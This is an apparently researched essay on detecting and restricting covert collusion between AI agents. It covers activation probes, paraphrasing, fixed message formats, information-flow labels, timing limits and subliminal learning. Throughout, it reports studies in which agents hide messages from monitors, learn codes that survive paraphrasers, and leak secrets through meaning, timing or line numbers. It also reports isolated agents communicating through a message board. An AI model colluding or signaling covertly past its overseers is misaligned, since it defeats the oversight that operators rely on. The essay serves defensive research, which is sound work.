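Differences in the agents' instructions may explain that weak result. Every colluder that Rose and colleagues trained on had instructions to collude, and no honest agent did. The final prompt was the same for all agents and omitted these instructions, but they remained in the colluders' context. A probe could therefore have learned to recognize an agent that had received such instructions, whether or not it followed them.

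Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested the Oxford probe on agents that received the same instructions as the colluders but refused to follow them. The probe did not distinguish the two groups (AUROC 0.46). They then trained their own probe with refusers among the examples, and it separated the groups perfectly. But the refusers' prompts also contained a note that they had decided not to take part, and the probe relied mostly on that note. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and the note from the context, the new probe's score fell to 0.61.

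Their episodes were committee votes and code reviews, but the colluding blackjack players also had instructions that the honest players lacked. That difference may explain the near-perfect scores in the blackjack episodes too.

Activations do seem to contain some trace of the decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave a group of agents identical prompts and let each choose whether to join the collusion. A probe trained on these choices scored 0.73 with the instructions removed, though it detected only 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also trained some models to pursue a collusive goal without instructions, and probes identified these almost perfectly (0.995), even from messages written before the agents had argued for their goal in public. They caution that the probes may have detected a by-product of this training rather than the goal.

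Reading the discussion would not have reliably revealed the collusion. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the group's secret choice before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman's best detector based on the agents' public positions caught 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A detector that uses the votes does far better, with an AUROC of 0.990, but it can only run after the committee has decided.

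Probes also require access to a model's activations. Developers have this access for their own models, as does anyone running a model whose weights are public. A company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't, and a company whose agents deal with another company's agents usually lacks access to the other company's models. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) describes detecting hidden messages across organizations without such access as an open problem.

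### Restricting without detecting

Cachin's result applies to an overseer who reads messages and passes them on unchanged. An overseer who rewrites them may destroy a code in the wording without knowing it was there.

An overseer who applies the same rule to every message doesn't need to decide whom to suspect. The FCC never had to work out which of the 1,551 bids ending in 1 were codes, because its menu stopped all bidders from choosing the last digits. Such a rule can't cause false alarms, but it burdens honest agents all the time. Rewriting only suspicious messages spares most honest agents this burden, but the overseer then needs a detector to find those messages.

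Restricting what agents can write also reduces how much hidden information even a perfectly secure scheme can send. Such a scheme has to imitate ordinary messages, so it can send no more information than their natural variety allows. Reducing that variety lowers the maximum for every agent, without the operator needing to know which agents, if any, have been signaling.

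## How much does paraphrasing remove?

In paraphrasing, a third model rewrites each message one agent sends to another, and the recipient sees only the rewritten version. Suppose the agents use "finished" to mean yes and "completed" to mean no. If the paraphraser picks between the two words without regard to the sender's choice, the recipient can't tell which answer the sender meant.

The overseer has to trust the paraphraser, though. If the paraphraser is a copy of the sender, it might recognize the code and preserve it. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) therefore calls for a paraphraser too weak to read the hidden message and preserve it. Roger and Greenblatt think using a weaker model need not lower quality much, because rewriting an answer is often easier than writing one. But a paraphraser far less capable than the sender may not understand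 the text well enough to rewrite it.

### What a perfect paraphraser leaves

Shannon's measure of information shows how much gets past even a perfect paraphraser. The *entropy* of a message, written H, is the average number of bits it takes to identify which message the sender chose. Let Y be the full text and S its meaning. The text determines the meaning, so one can identify a text by identifying its meaning and then the wording of that meaning:

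H(Y) = H(S) + H(Y|S).

Here H(S) is the information in the choice of what to say, and H(Y|S) is the information in the choice of how to say it. A perfect paraphraser keeps the meaning but chooses new wording that does not depend on the sender's wording, so it removes H(Y|S) and leaves H(S).

Suppose an agent has to summarize a report on a software project. It can choose from eight equally useful angles, such as cost, delays or security, and word each one in 16 equally good ways. That makes 128 possible summaries, so its choice can carry 7 bits: 3 in the angle and 4 in the wording. A perfect paraphraser removes the 4 bits in the wording but leaves the 3 in the angle, because a summary about delays is still about delays after rewriting.

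A hidden message carried by a text's meaning is called a semantic payload. Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues argue in *Hand and Brain* that such a payload survives any paraphrase that preserves meaning.

A careless paraphraser would not do much better. Suppose it garbles one summary in ten so badly that the summary seems to be about one of the other seven angles, picked at random. This spoils a tenth of the honest work, but the agents can still send 2.25 bits per summary, only a quarter less than they could without the garbling.

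The FCC's menu of bids had the same limitation. Bidders could no longer signal through the digits of their bids, but they still chose which license to contest, so they could still make retaliating bids.

How much capacity for covert signaling remains after paraphrasing depends on the task. If an agent has to report the total of an invoice, only one answer is correct, so H(S) is zero unless the agent is willing to give a wrong one. An agent asked for advice or a progress report has far more choice. It can also be hard to separate wording from meaning. A list of five items has 120 possible orders, so the choice of order can carry 6.9 bits. If the order might show an honest reader which item is most urgent, a careful paraphraser will keep it.

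### Codes in the wording

Roger and Greenblatt measured how many hidden bits survive rewriting. Their main concern was a model that hides steps of its reasoning in a text and picks them up again later, but their test also applies to a message from one agent to another. It had four steps:

- An encoder answered an ordinary question and hid a random string of bits in the answer.
- GPT-3.5 rewrote the answer. In one version it also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to it.
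- A decoder tried to recover the bits from the rewritten answer.
- GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers before and after rewriting.

The researchers built six hiding schemes. They adapted two from watermarking, which marks a model's text by slightly shifting its word choice. The other four relied on instructions, such as opening with one of 16 introductions. The encoder and decoder shared the scheme in advance and could run programs that a model on its own could not, so the hidden messages had a better chance of getting through than they would have had between models of the time.

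Some schemes hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost all of them carried fewer than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per thousand characters. Only the schemes that lowered quality the most still carried more than 1 bit per answer.

One of these exceptions used invented acronyms. A paraphraser that can't distinguish invented acronyms from real ones may leave them unchanged, and a single acronym can hold a long message. In Roger and Greenblatt's formula, an answer hides n bits, and the recipient and the paraphraser each independently detect the hiding place with probability q. The message gets through if only the recipient detects it, so the capacity is about nq(1 − q). With 30 bits and q = 0.5, that is 7.5 bits per answer, even though the paraphraser detects half the messages. A separate check for suspicious text ruled out the most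 blatant acronyms, but a version that took this check into account still got an average of 2 bits through, with only a small loss of quality.

Two bits would be enough to reveal the secret in the experiment by Dineen and colleagues, so even a good result here does not protect a small secret. The capacity estimates may also be somewhat low, because the main method treated any imperfectly recovered message as worthless, though two other methods gave similar results.

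The six schemes mostly hid messages in wording or irrelevant details, so they did not test semantic payloads properly. Roger and Greenblatt foresaw that such payloads could survive paraphrasing, noting that a weak paraphraser may be unable to replace a well-chosen example with a different one, or to tell whether it can safely swap two steps in a program. They suggest penalizing agents for text that is hard to paraphrase, such as text that uses a nonstandard example.

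*STEGOGUARD-LM* shows in a newer test that even a good paraphraser helps little if the overseer applies it selectively. The sender in this test hid one to four bits in its choice of synonyms.

| Which messages the overseer rewrote | Hidden messages stopped | Ordinary texts rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Those flagged by a sensitive detector | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
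| Those flagged by a cautious detector | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The rewriting was the same in all three rows. The cautious detector simply missed almost every synonym code, so the messages passed through unchanged. ("Stopped" means that the recipient could not recover the whole message. It may still have recovered part of it.)

### Agents that learn to get past the paraphraser

In these tests, the sender could not adjust its code to the paraphraser. Agents that find out which of their messages worked can keep using whatever survives. According to *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Mathew and colleagues (2025) got models to develop hidden messages under an overseer and a paraphraser, and neither defense consistently prevented the hidden communication. One method trained the models. The other let them learn from feedback without changing the models themselves. As Dineen and colleagues describe it, separate models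 studied the results and rewrote the agents' instructions.

Dineen and colleagues then showed that agents can do this without such help. They paired copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in a simulated security incident. The sender knew which of four network connections was malicious but had instructions to keep this confidential. It summarized a public report, a monitor checked the summary, and the recipient chose which connection to block. Both then learned whether the choice was correct. Over 60 rounds, the pairs came to use ordinary phrasing as a code.

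In one test, a paraphraser rewrote only the final messages of pairs that had already developed a code. In the other, it rewrote every message from the first round on. The right-hand column gives the least information a recipient must be getting to guess correctly that often.

| Rewriting | Correct choices | Information per message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | at least 1.9 bits |
| Only after the code had formed | 45% | at least 0.14 bits |
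| From the first round | 75% to 87.5% | at least 0.8 to 1.3 bits |
| (Blind guessing) | 25% | 0 |

Paraphrasing seemed very effective against a code that agents had developed without it, but much less effective against pairs of agents that had learned with the paraphraser in place. Such pairs have an incentive to signal through differences that paraphrasing preserves, such as which facts from the report they mention. An operator who tests a paraphraser only on codes developed without it may therefore greatly overestimate how much protection it gives.

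The test with rewriting from the start included only three pairs, although all three succeeded. The paraphraser was also another copy of Sol, so it may have preserved distinctions that a different model would have lost.

### Rewriting by type of code

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* compares codes in form, wording and meaning directly. It also defines hidden content differently from Cachin. Instead of asking whether a message looks unusual, it asks how useful the message is to the recipient and to a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. Each model makes some decision with and without the message, and the overseer measures how much the message improves it. The *steganographic gap* is

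Δ = (recipient's improvement) − (trusted model's improvement).

If a message helps the recipient more than it helps another model, it probably contains something that only the recipient can read. This measure can reveal even a perfectly secure code, because the overseer doesn't need to know how an honest agent writes. If both models can read a signal equally well, the gap between them is zero and the signal does not count as hidden. This happened when researchers trained a model to favor some loan applicants through the tone of its summaries, because an untrained model could read the tone as well as the recipient could.

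The measure also has weaknesses. The overseer has to test a decision that the hidden information affects, and will miss information that the recipient saves for later. A recipient that knows about the test may do badly on purpose. A less capable trusted model can make the gap look larger than it is.

To test paraphrasing, the researchers used loan applications from English and Welsh applicants. In the data, nationality determined the correct decision, while the applicants' finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. The researchers trained a model to write summaries that never mentioned nationality but signaled it with one of six codes, and to decide on loans from those summaries alone. Before paraphrasing, the decisions were all correct with every code.

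They then tried two paraphrasers, which were the same model with different instructions. The mild one had to standardize the style and keep every detail. The aggressive one had to disrupt any possible code in the formatting, word choice or sentence structure while preserving the meaning. The table shows how often the decisions were still correct, based on 1,000 summaries per code.

| Where the signal was | Type | Mild | Aggressive |
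|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | Form | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | Form | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | Wording | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | Wording | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | Meaning | 100% | 95% |
| Favorable or unfavorable reading of the same facts | Meaning | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser defeated only one of the six codes, although all of them were simple. The aggressive one did much better against codes carried by form and wording, but had almost no effect on the two carried by meaning, even though between 68% and 83% of the pairs of neighboring words in those summaries were new. For the code based on a favorable or unfavorable reading of facts, the gap between the recipient and the trusted model was 28 percentage points before aggressive rewriting and 30 after.

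Some of the lower figures also leave a usable signal. An accuracy of 38% is worse than chance, so a recipient that noticed this and reversed its decisions would be right 62% of the time. The 74% accuracy for lists makes a single summary unreliable, but if the sender repeated the same one-bit signal in nine messages and the errors were independent, a recipient that went with the majority would be right 94% of the time. An overseer would need to bring accuracy close to 50% to stop signaling between agents that can exchange many messages.

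The researchers planted these codes deliberately, and codes that arise in training may be less distinct and easier to destroy. Loan summaries also give the writer a lot of freedom in how to present an applicant. The results therefore show that paraphrasing can fail to remove information hidden in a text's meaning, but not how often it would fail in practice.

### Taking the choice away from the sender

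Krzyzanowski and colleagues built four models with semantic payloads. One was an artificial model of choices between strategies for hard math problems, so they could calculate its capacity exactly. The other three were small language models that they trained to hide messages in a summary's perspective, a program's algorithm or a short story's narrative mode. In every case they could measure, paraphrasing failed to remove the hidden message.

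Their alternative uses two models, a strong "brain" that the operator does not trust and a small "hand" that it does. The hand must never have seen the secret. Whenever the brain could go in several directions, the hand writes the first few words of the next passage and the brain continues from there. Because the hand chooses the direction without knowing the secret, the choice can't reveal it. Lampson's stronger remedy for the bill used the same principle and had the customer, rather than the service, calculate the amount.

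In the math model, paraphrasing reduced the capacity from 2.13 bits per decision point, equivalent to a free choice among four or five strategies, to 0.08 bits, with a task accuracy of 96%. The sender would then need about 27 decision points to send what it could previously send in one. The result held with four different hands. An agent that made a hundred such decisions could still pass on about 8 bits.

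The researchers knew the code in the math model, which an overseer usually would not. For the three trained models, they report only that the recipient made some errors and that task accuracy fell slightly. Even if a tenth of the bits arrived wrong, more than half of the information could still get through. A brain might also write a few words in the direction the hand had chosen and then change direction. The operator must also be able to interrupt the brain mid-answer, which paraphrasing does not require.

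Another approach is to make the hidden content readable. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* describes a model that had learned private code words for heads and tails while keeping track of coin flips. The researchers trained a small paraphraser on its texts, rewarding it for closing the gap between the recipient and a trusted model and penalizing it if the recipient's answer changed. This almost eliminated the gap, mainly because the trusted model could understand the paraphrased text. A paraphraser trained without the reward for closing the gap did not achieve this.

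An overseer who can read the hidden content can decide whether to block it. But this kind of training requires access to the recipient's decisions and a task with known answers where the code affects performance. An overseer who has no guess about what the agents are hiding has no obvious task to train on.

### What paraphrasing costs

Aggressive rewriting also damaged the loan summaries. For each code, a model compared 100 originals with their rewritten versions. Overall, it classified 3% of the mild paraphraser's summaries as damaged and 16% of the aggressive paraphraser's, with the aggressive rate ranging from 12% to 24% across the six codes. Exact amounts became "more than $11,000", twelve years became "a decade and a half", and annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses, a twelvefold error.

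Such errors can change decisions. The researchers took 2,000 summaries without any code and had the trusted model decide on the loans using the original summaries and then the rewritten ones.

| | Original | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions correct | 69% | 67% | 66% |
| Good applications approved | 71% | 69% | 74% |
| Bad applications rejected | 67% | 66% | 59% |

Overall accuracy fell by 3 percentage points, which an operator might accept. But the share of bad applications that the model approved rose from 33% to 41%. The researchers attribute this to vaguer language, which removed warning signs such as high expenses. An operator who checked only overall accuracy would not notice that the paraphraser had made lending more lenient.

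The aggressive paraphraser made summaries 32% longer for the "employment" or "job" code and 14% longer for the favorable or unfavorable readings. It made them 4% to 10% shorter for the other four codes. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, a sensitive detector sent a third of ordinary texts for rewriting, and the average length of all ordinary texts rose by 7%. Since the rest passed through unchanged, the rewritten ones must have grown by about 22%. The unchanged texts also raised the average similarity in meaning to the original, which was 0.99 over all texts but 0.96 over the rewritten ones (1 means identical). Neither similarity score shows whether the facts were still correct.

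Paraphrasing's effect on answer quality depends on the task. Roger and Greenblatt found that it reduced performance by 8% on a varied set of everyday requests. On math problems, GPT-4's answers kept almost all of their advantage over GPT-3.5's own answers after GPT-3.5 rewrote them. Roger and Greenblatt expect little loss in areas such as programming, medicine and law, where a strong model mainly contributes insight that a weaker model can restate, and more loss in poetry or editing, where the exact wording matters. At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 rewrite GPT-4's answers increased the cost by only 5% but the waiting time by 50%.

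Paraphrasing can also interfere with a model's reasoning if the model has to continue from the paraphrased text. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing removed expressions of doubt, which help models notice and correct mistakes, and that the models' reasoning became less accurate. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that paraphrasing can moderately reduce performance in models not trained to handle it, but cites evidence from Anthropic's Mythos that current models can cope with some forms of it after such training.

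An operator could avoid the worst factual errors by having software copy names, dates and amounts into the rewritten message unchanged. The sender would then know that these details reach the recipient exactly as written. Where even an honest agent would have some freedom in choosing a figure, such as an estimated cost, the sender could hide a code in the last digits, as bidders did in the early spectrum auctions.

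## Can fixed formats and message limits do better?

Paraphrasing changes a message's wording but leaves the sender free to choose its content. A fixed format limits both by giving the sender a form to fill in. Like the FCC's menu of bids, the format applies to every message.

Suppose one agent inspects a company's servers and reports to another agent that schedules repairs. The report form has four fields (condition, likely cause, urgency and recommended action), each with five permitted values. This allows 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible reports, so one report can carry at most 9.3 bits.

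This ceiling holds only if the form settles everything else as well. Small freedoms add up quickly:

| What the form leaves open | Options | Extra capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the four fields | 24 | 4.6 |
| Leaving any field blank | 6 per field instead of 5 | 1.1 |
| The second of the minute when the agent sends it | 60 | 5.9 |
| A cost estimate from $10,000 to $99,999, to the dollar | 90,000 | 16.5 |
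| The same estimate, rounded down to the thousand | 90 | 6.5 |

A single cost estimate given to the dollar could carry more information than the four fields combined. Rounding it removes 10 bits and probably loses nothing an honest agent needs to convey, because nobody can predict a repair bill to the dollar.

An overseer can lower the ceiling further by checking fields against facts. If the server's logs show its condition and the likely cause, the agent has a free choice only in the other two fields, which leaves 25 possible reports, or 4.6 bits per report. The overseer doesn't need to check every report. If it checks one in ten at random, an agent that lies in twenty reports has an 88% chance of getting caught at least once.

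Forms also make hidden messages easier to detect, because an overseer can learn how often honest agents choose each of a field's five values, which it could hardly do for prose. Suppose honest agents rate the urgency as "normal" 80% of the time and use each of the other four ratings 5% of the time. A colluding agent that matches these frequencies can send only 1.1 bits through the field instead of 2.3. If all four fields have these frequencies and are independent of one another, the limit for the whole report falls from 9.3 bits to 4.5.

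### Discretion that honest agents need

The FCC could remove the last digits of bids and lose very little, because bidders had no honest use for them. But an agent's discretion is often the reason for using it. If the logs determined every field of the server report, a simple program could fill it in and the company wouldn't need a language model. The agent is useful for fields like urgency, where it has to weigh things that nobody listed in advance, but an overseer can't easily check those fields.

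The opportunity for covert signaling therefore depends on how much discretion the sender keeps, and a format that looks strict can still leave a lot of it.

Removing a choice does little harm where honest recipients don't rely on it, as with the airlines' ticket dates. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a similar European case, in which container shipping companies had been announcing future price increases that did not bind them. The European Commission imposed no fines but made the companies stop publishing such intentions. A message field in which an agent states its plans resembles those announcements if nothing holds the agent to the plans. But shipping customers could manage without announcements they couldn't rely on, whereas agents that share work may need the field to avoid doing the same job twice.

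### What forms cost in three tasks

The closest tests of such forms come from research on prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something an agent will read, such as a product review. The agent is being tricked rather than colluding, but the defense also works by limiting what one agent can pass to another.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two agents. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text but can't take actions, and a privileged agent takes the actions without ever seeing the text. The quarantined agent can send the privileged agent only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false answers and items from a preset list, though a developer can combine several of these in one form.

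They built forms for three tasks:

- For online shopping, the quarantined agent gave each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for how relevant it was. The buying agent saw the median scores and the number of reviews.
- For scheduling a meeting, it turned the other person's emails into a list of suggested time slots.
- For fixing software, it turned a bug report into a category, the expected size of the fix and a list of places in the code to look at.

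| Task | Cases | Success with free text | Success with the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 500 | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling | 100 | 90% | 91% |
| Fixing bugs | 180 | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The forms stopped every injected instruction. Without them, the attacks succeeded in 32% of shopping cases, 63% of scheduling cases and 99% of bug-fixing cases.

The forms did not measurably reduce performance in the first two tasks, but these were easy tests. The simulated store originally had no reviews (the researchers had GPT-4o write them), so the buying agent could probably find the right product without reading any. In the scheduling task, a meeting counted as a success if it fit both people's calendars, and the form listed exactly the times needed to check that.

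In a bug report, by contrast, any detail the user mentions could be useful. Jacob and colleagues attribute the 23-percentage-point drop to the loss of such details. They had tested many versions of the form before choosing this one. A form seems to hurt performance a lot only when its designer can't know in advance what the recipient will need, because finding that out is part of the task.

The bug-fixing form would also be a poor defense against covert signaling. The following count assumes a project with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each, and a report that lists one place in the code:

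| Field | Options | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Category of bug | 52 | 5.7 |
| Expected size of the fix | 3 | 1.6 |
| File | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| First and last line | 500,500 | 18.9 |
| Why this place matters | 8 | 3.0 |
| Total | | 39.2 |

Each additional place adds about 32 bits. Many of these reports would look absurd to anyone who knew the code, so a careful sender could use only part of this capacity. But nearly half of this capacity is in the line numbers, where small changes, like changes to the last digits of a bid, are unlikely to look odd. It rarely matters to the agent fixing the bug whether a suspicious passage ends at line 412 or line 413. Rounding both line numbers to blocks of ten would remove 6.6 of their 18.9 bits. Having the agent instead pick from a list of the file's 30 functions would leave only 4.9 bits, and might suit an honest agent just as well.

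The scheduling form has a similar weakness. A week in the experiment had 63 one-hour slots, so proposing one slot can carry 6 bits and proposing three can carry 15.3. If the agent may list the three in any order, the order can carry another 2.6 bits. If it may propose as many slots as it likes, the list can carry 63 bits, because each slot can be on it or not. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to stop attackers from spelling out instructions in them, but they do not limit the size of whole numbers in general, and a number of unlimited length can carry any amount of information.

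The form also had a free-text description of the meeting, which the scheduling agent copied into the calendar but could not read. This protected the scheduling agent from planted instructions, but another agent with access to the calendar could read the description. An operator worried about signaling would have to restrict that text too.

### Labels for secret and untrusted data

Forms treat all messages alike. Information-flow control instead labels data and uses the labels to limit what an agent may do with it. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which record how sensitive information is and so where it may go, from integrity labels, which record how far an agent can trust it when deciding what to do.

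The labels follow the data when an agent combines it. In an example from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), with names added here, Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another. Only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. If the labels instead record who could have written each document, the summary's label lists all four people, since any of them could have influenced it.

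Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES on this principle. Before an agent does anything with consequences, such as sending an email, software checks the labels. It can require that no untrusted text influenced the decision and that every recipient has permission to read the contents.

An agent that read one untrusted email could soon do little under these rules. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data behind a placeholder, which the agent can pass on without reading. If the agent needs to know something about the data, it can ask a separate quarantined model and specify the type of answer. FIDES ranks these types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a list to free text.

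Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and put any meeting in the calendar. The agent asks the quarantined model whether there is a request and gets a yes or a no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details, and the agent passes them to the calendar without reading them. The agent's decision therefore depends on at most 1 bit of information from the emails.

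Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with prompt injection attacks. The table gives success rates without attacks.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
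| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The checks stopped all the attacks, but they halved the ordinary agent's success rate. FIDES recovered some of the loss but still did much worse than an agent with no protection, partly because GPT-4o often confused the placeholders. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's success rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

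These figures measure the labels and placeholders but not the restricted answers. Costa and colleagues left those out of the test because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them. By their classification, the agent had to see the data before choosing its next steps in 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in more than 40% of banking and Slack tasks. Restricting answers to a few bits would mainly affect tasks where the agent has to see the data first.

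### Plans made in advance

CaMeL is another system with a privileged and a quarantined model. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the privileged model writes a plan from the user's request alone, the quarantined model processes outside data but cannot act, and software checks each step of the plan against security rules. The paper describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of unprotected agents.

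*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later tested CaMeL on teams of agents and found a larger drop in task success. In each of its 112 industrial maintenance tasks, one agent delegated work to four specialists. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

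Most failures happened because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step halfway through if it finds it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can't. In several cases, a specialist could not find data for the machine or dates requested and returned data for something similar instead. The agent in charge had already written its plan, so it carried on with the wrong data.

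Even with each agent protected separately, an agent could copy untrusted text into its instructions to another agent, which then treated the text as trusted. To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues split each message into an instruction part and a data part, and used software to keep anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. This lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than 1 point for the two strongest models.

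These systems protect honest agents from outsiders. They would do less against agents that wanted to signal to each other, for two reasons.

One limitation is that secret or untrusted data can still determine which branch of a plan an agent follows. A plan with ten yes-or-no branches can reveal up to 10 bits to anyone who sees which steps the agent takes. FIDES has the same limitation. It stops an agent from copying a secret into a message but not from revealing it through the order of its actions. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but rejected it because it would essentially stop an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret.

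The data part of a message can also still be free text, which the next agent's quarantined model can read even though its privileged model never sees it. Two colluding quarantined models could exchange information this way, although neither could act on it directly. To prevent that, an operator would have to restrict the data as well as the instructions, which would cause the same loss of context as in the bug-fixing task.

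### Limits on when and how often agents write

When a form limits how much information each message can carry, limiting the number of messages also limits the total, as in Lampson's problem of the bill. If the server agent may send only twenty reports per job, it can reveal at most 186 bits through the four fields during that job.

An agent can still signal through the timing of its reports when its numbers are limited. If it can report at any second of an hour, its choice of second can carry 11.8 bits, more than the four fields can. Batching removes this information because the overseer collects the reports, puts them in a standard order (by server name, for example) and delivers them together on the hour. Every agent also has to report every hour, even if it has nothing to say, because otherwise its silence could be a signal.

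An hour's delay is harmless for routine maintenance but not for a server that has just failed. If the overseer lets urgent reports through immediately, a colluding agent can mark a report as urgent and use its timing to signal again. The overseer could limit urgent reports to a few a week and check afterwards whether each was urgent.

The FCC also batched bids into rounds, but USWest could still send McLeod a message by bidding on Rochester and Waterloo in the same round.

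Overseers can also add noise, for example by delaying each message by a random number of seconds. This blurs small differences in timing, but a patient sender can use larger ones. If the delay is never longer than a minute, the recipient can still tell whether the sender wrote at noon or at 12:05. Hiding that difference would take much longer delays, which honest recipients may not tolerate.

Adding noise to the content is even less attractive. If an overseer flips 10% of yes-or-no answers at random, each answer can still carry 0.53 bits. Flipping 25% reduces this to 0.19 bits, but honest recipients then get a wrong answer a quarter of the time. Noise is most useful for details that honest recipients ignore, and an overseer can usually remove those altogether.

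Failed attempts can leak information as well. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite Garby and colleagues' finding that when CaMeL retries a plan that a security rule has blocked, the pattern of failures can reveal something about protected data. Their own version of CaMeL does not retry. A form that rejects invalid entries similarly needs a rule that keeps the recipient from seeing how many attempts the sender made.

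The U.S. Department of Defense's 1985 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* set thresholds for covert channel speeds. It treated more than 100 bits a second as high, since many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and less than 1 bit a second as acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel that could exceed 1 bit in ten seconds. The Department tolerated some covert signaling because slowing covert channels often slowed the computer for its legitimate users too.

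The server agent's form would do well by these standards. One report a minute can carry 0.15 bits a second, which is acceptable but fast enough to be worth recording. That is still about 13,400 bits a day, and a channel running at 1 bit a second could carry 86,400 bits a day, or several pages of ordinary text. Thresholds per second made sense for computers that held large volumes of classified files, because a slow leak would take a long time to reveal many of them. An agent may know only one thing worth leaking, so a limit on the total bits sent in each job is more relevant than a limit on speed.

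### Traits passed on through numbers

An experiment on *subliminal learning* seems at first to show that even a very strict format can fail. Cloud and colleagues (2025; published in Nature in 2026) told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers in the required format and trained another model, the student, on the rest. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes picked up the teacher's trait, although the data never mentioned it.

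GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, named the owl as its favorite animal in 12% of its answers before it was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored owls, and in more than 60% afterward. Harmful tendencies could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

The format restricted the type of content but not the amount. A three-digit number can carry about 10 bits, so thousands of sequences of such numbers can carry far more information than any sensible limit on messages between two agents would allow.

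The teacher was probably not sending a coded message either. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, the models that developers start from before further training. When both start from the same base, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers changes its internal settings in ways that also make it resemble the teacher in other respects. Cloud and colleagues proved a simplified version of this for a single small step of training.

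Training also differs from conversation because reading a message usually leaves an agent's internal settings unchanged. When Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training it on them, the model did not pick up the trait. So the experiment does not suggest that one agent could pass on a preference by sending another a few numbers.

If the operator later trains a model on the agents' messages, as a company might do to improve its agents, forcing those messages into a fixed format would not reliably keep unwanted traits out of the new model. Starting from a different base model than the agents' would be a better precaution against this effect. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that reduces computation by adding a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaving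 the rest unchanged.

### Channels outside the form

All these limits apply only to messages that pass through the overseer. The message board that METR investigated was outside them, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* listed communication between isolated tasks among the problems its own agents had found while testing its new defenses.

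## Can a channel of one bit do serious harm?

Fixed formats and message limits can shrink a covert channel to a few bits, or to a small fraction of a bit per message. In a June 2026 note, Schroeder de Witt argues that a small leak doesn't necessarily mean little harm when the parties are capable agents. He calls this the *strategic confinement problem*, after Lampson's problem of the bill.

### The argument

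It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A limit on capacity caps how much can leak, at the capacity of one message times the number of messages.
2. A strategic sender, one that can reason about what its messages will lead to, spends that capacity on the most damaging fact it knows.
3. The sender and recipient don't have to discuss which fact that is, because they share a *focal point*, an option that each expects the other to find obvious.
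4. Therefore a small leak can do great harm.

If an ordinary program leaks one random bit of a customer's record, the bit will probably come from a postcode or an old invoice and be useless on its own. A strategic agent can reduce the whole record to one judgment, such as whether the customer is a good credit risk, and send only that. The recipient has to know which question the bit answers, but the focal point establishes this beforehand without using any of the channel's capacity.

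### A long record and one fact

Suppose a customer's agent is looking for a loan. It can read the customer's financial records, which come to a million bits (about 125,000 characters). Half of such customers expect to lose their jobs soon. A lender would refuse a customer if it knew they expected this, so the agent has instructions not to tell the lender's agent. An overseer limits each message between the two agents to 0.01 bits of hidden information.

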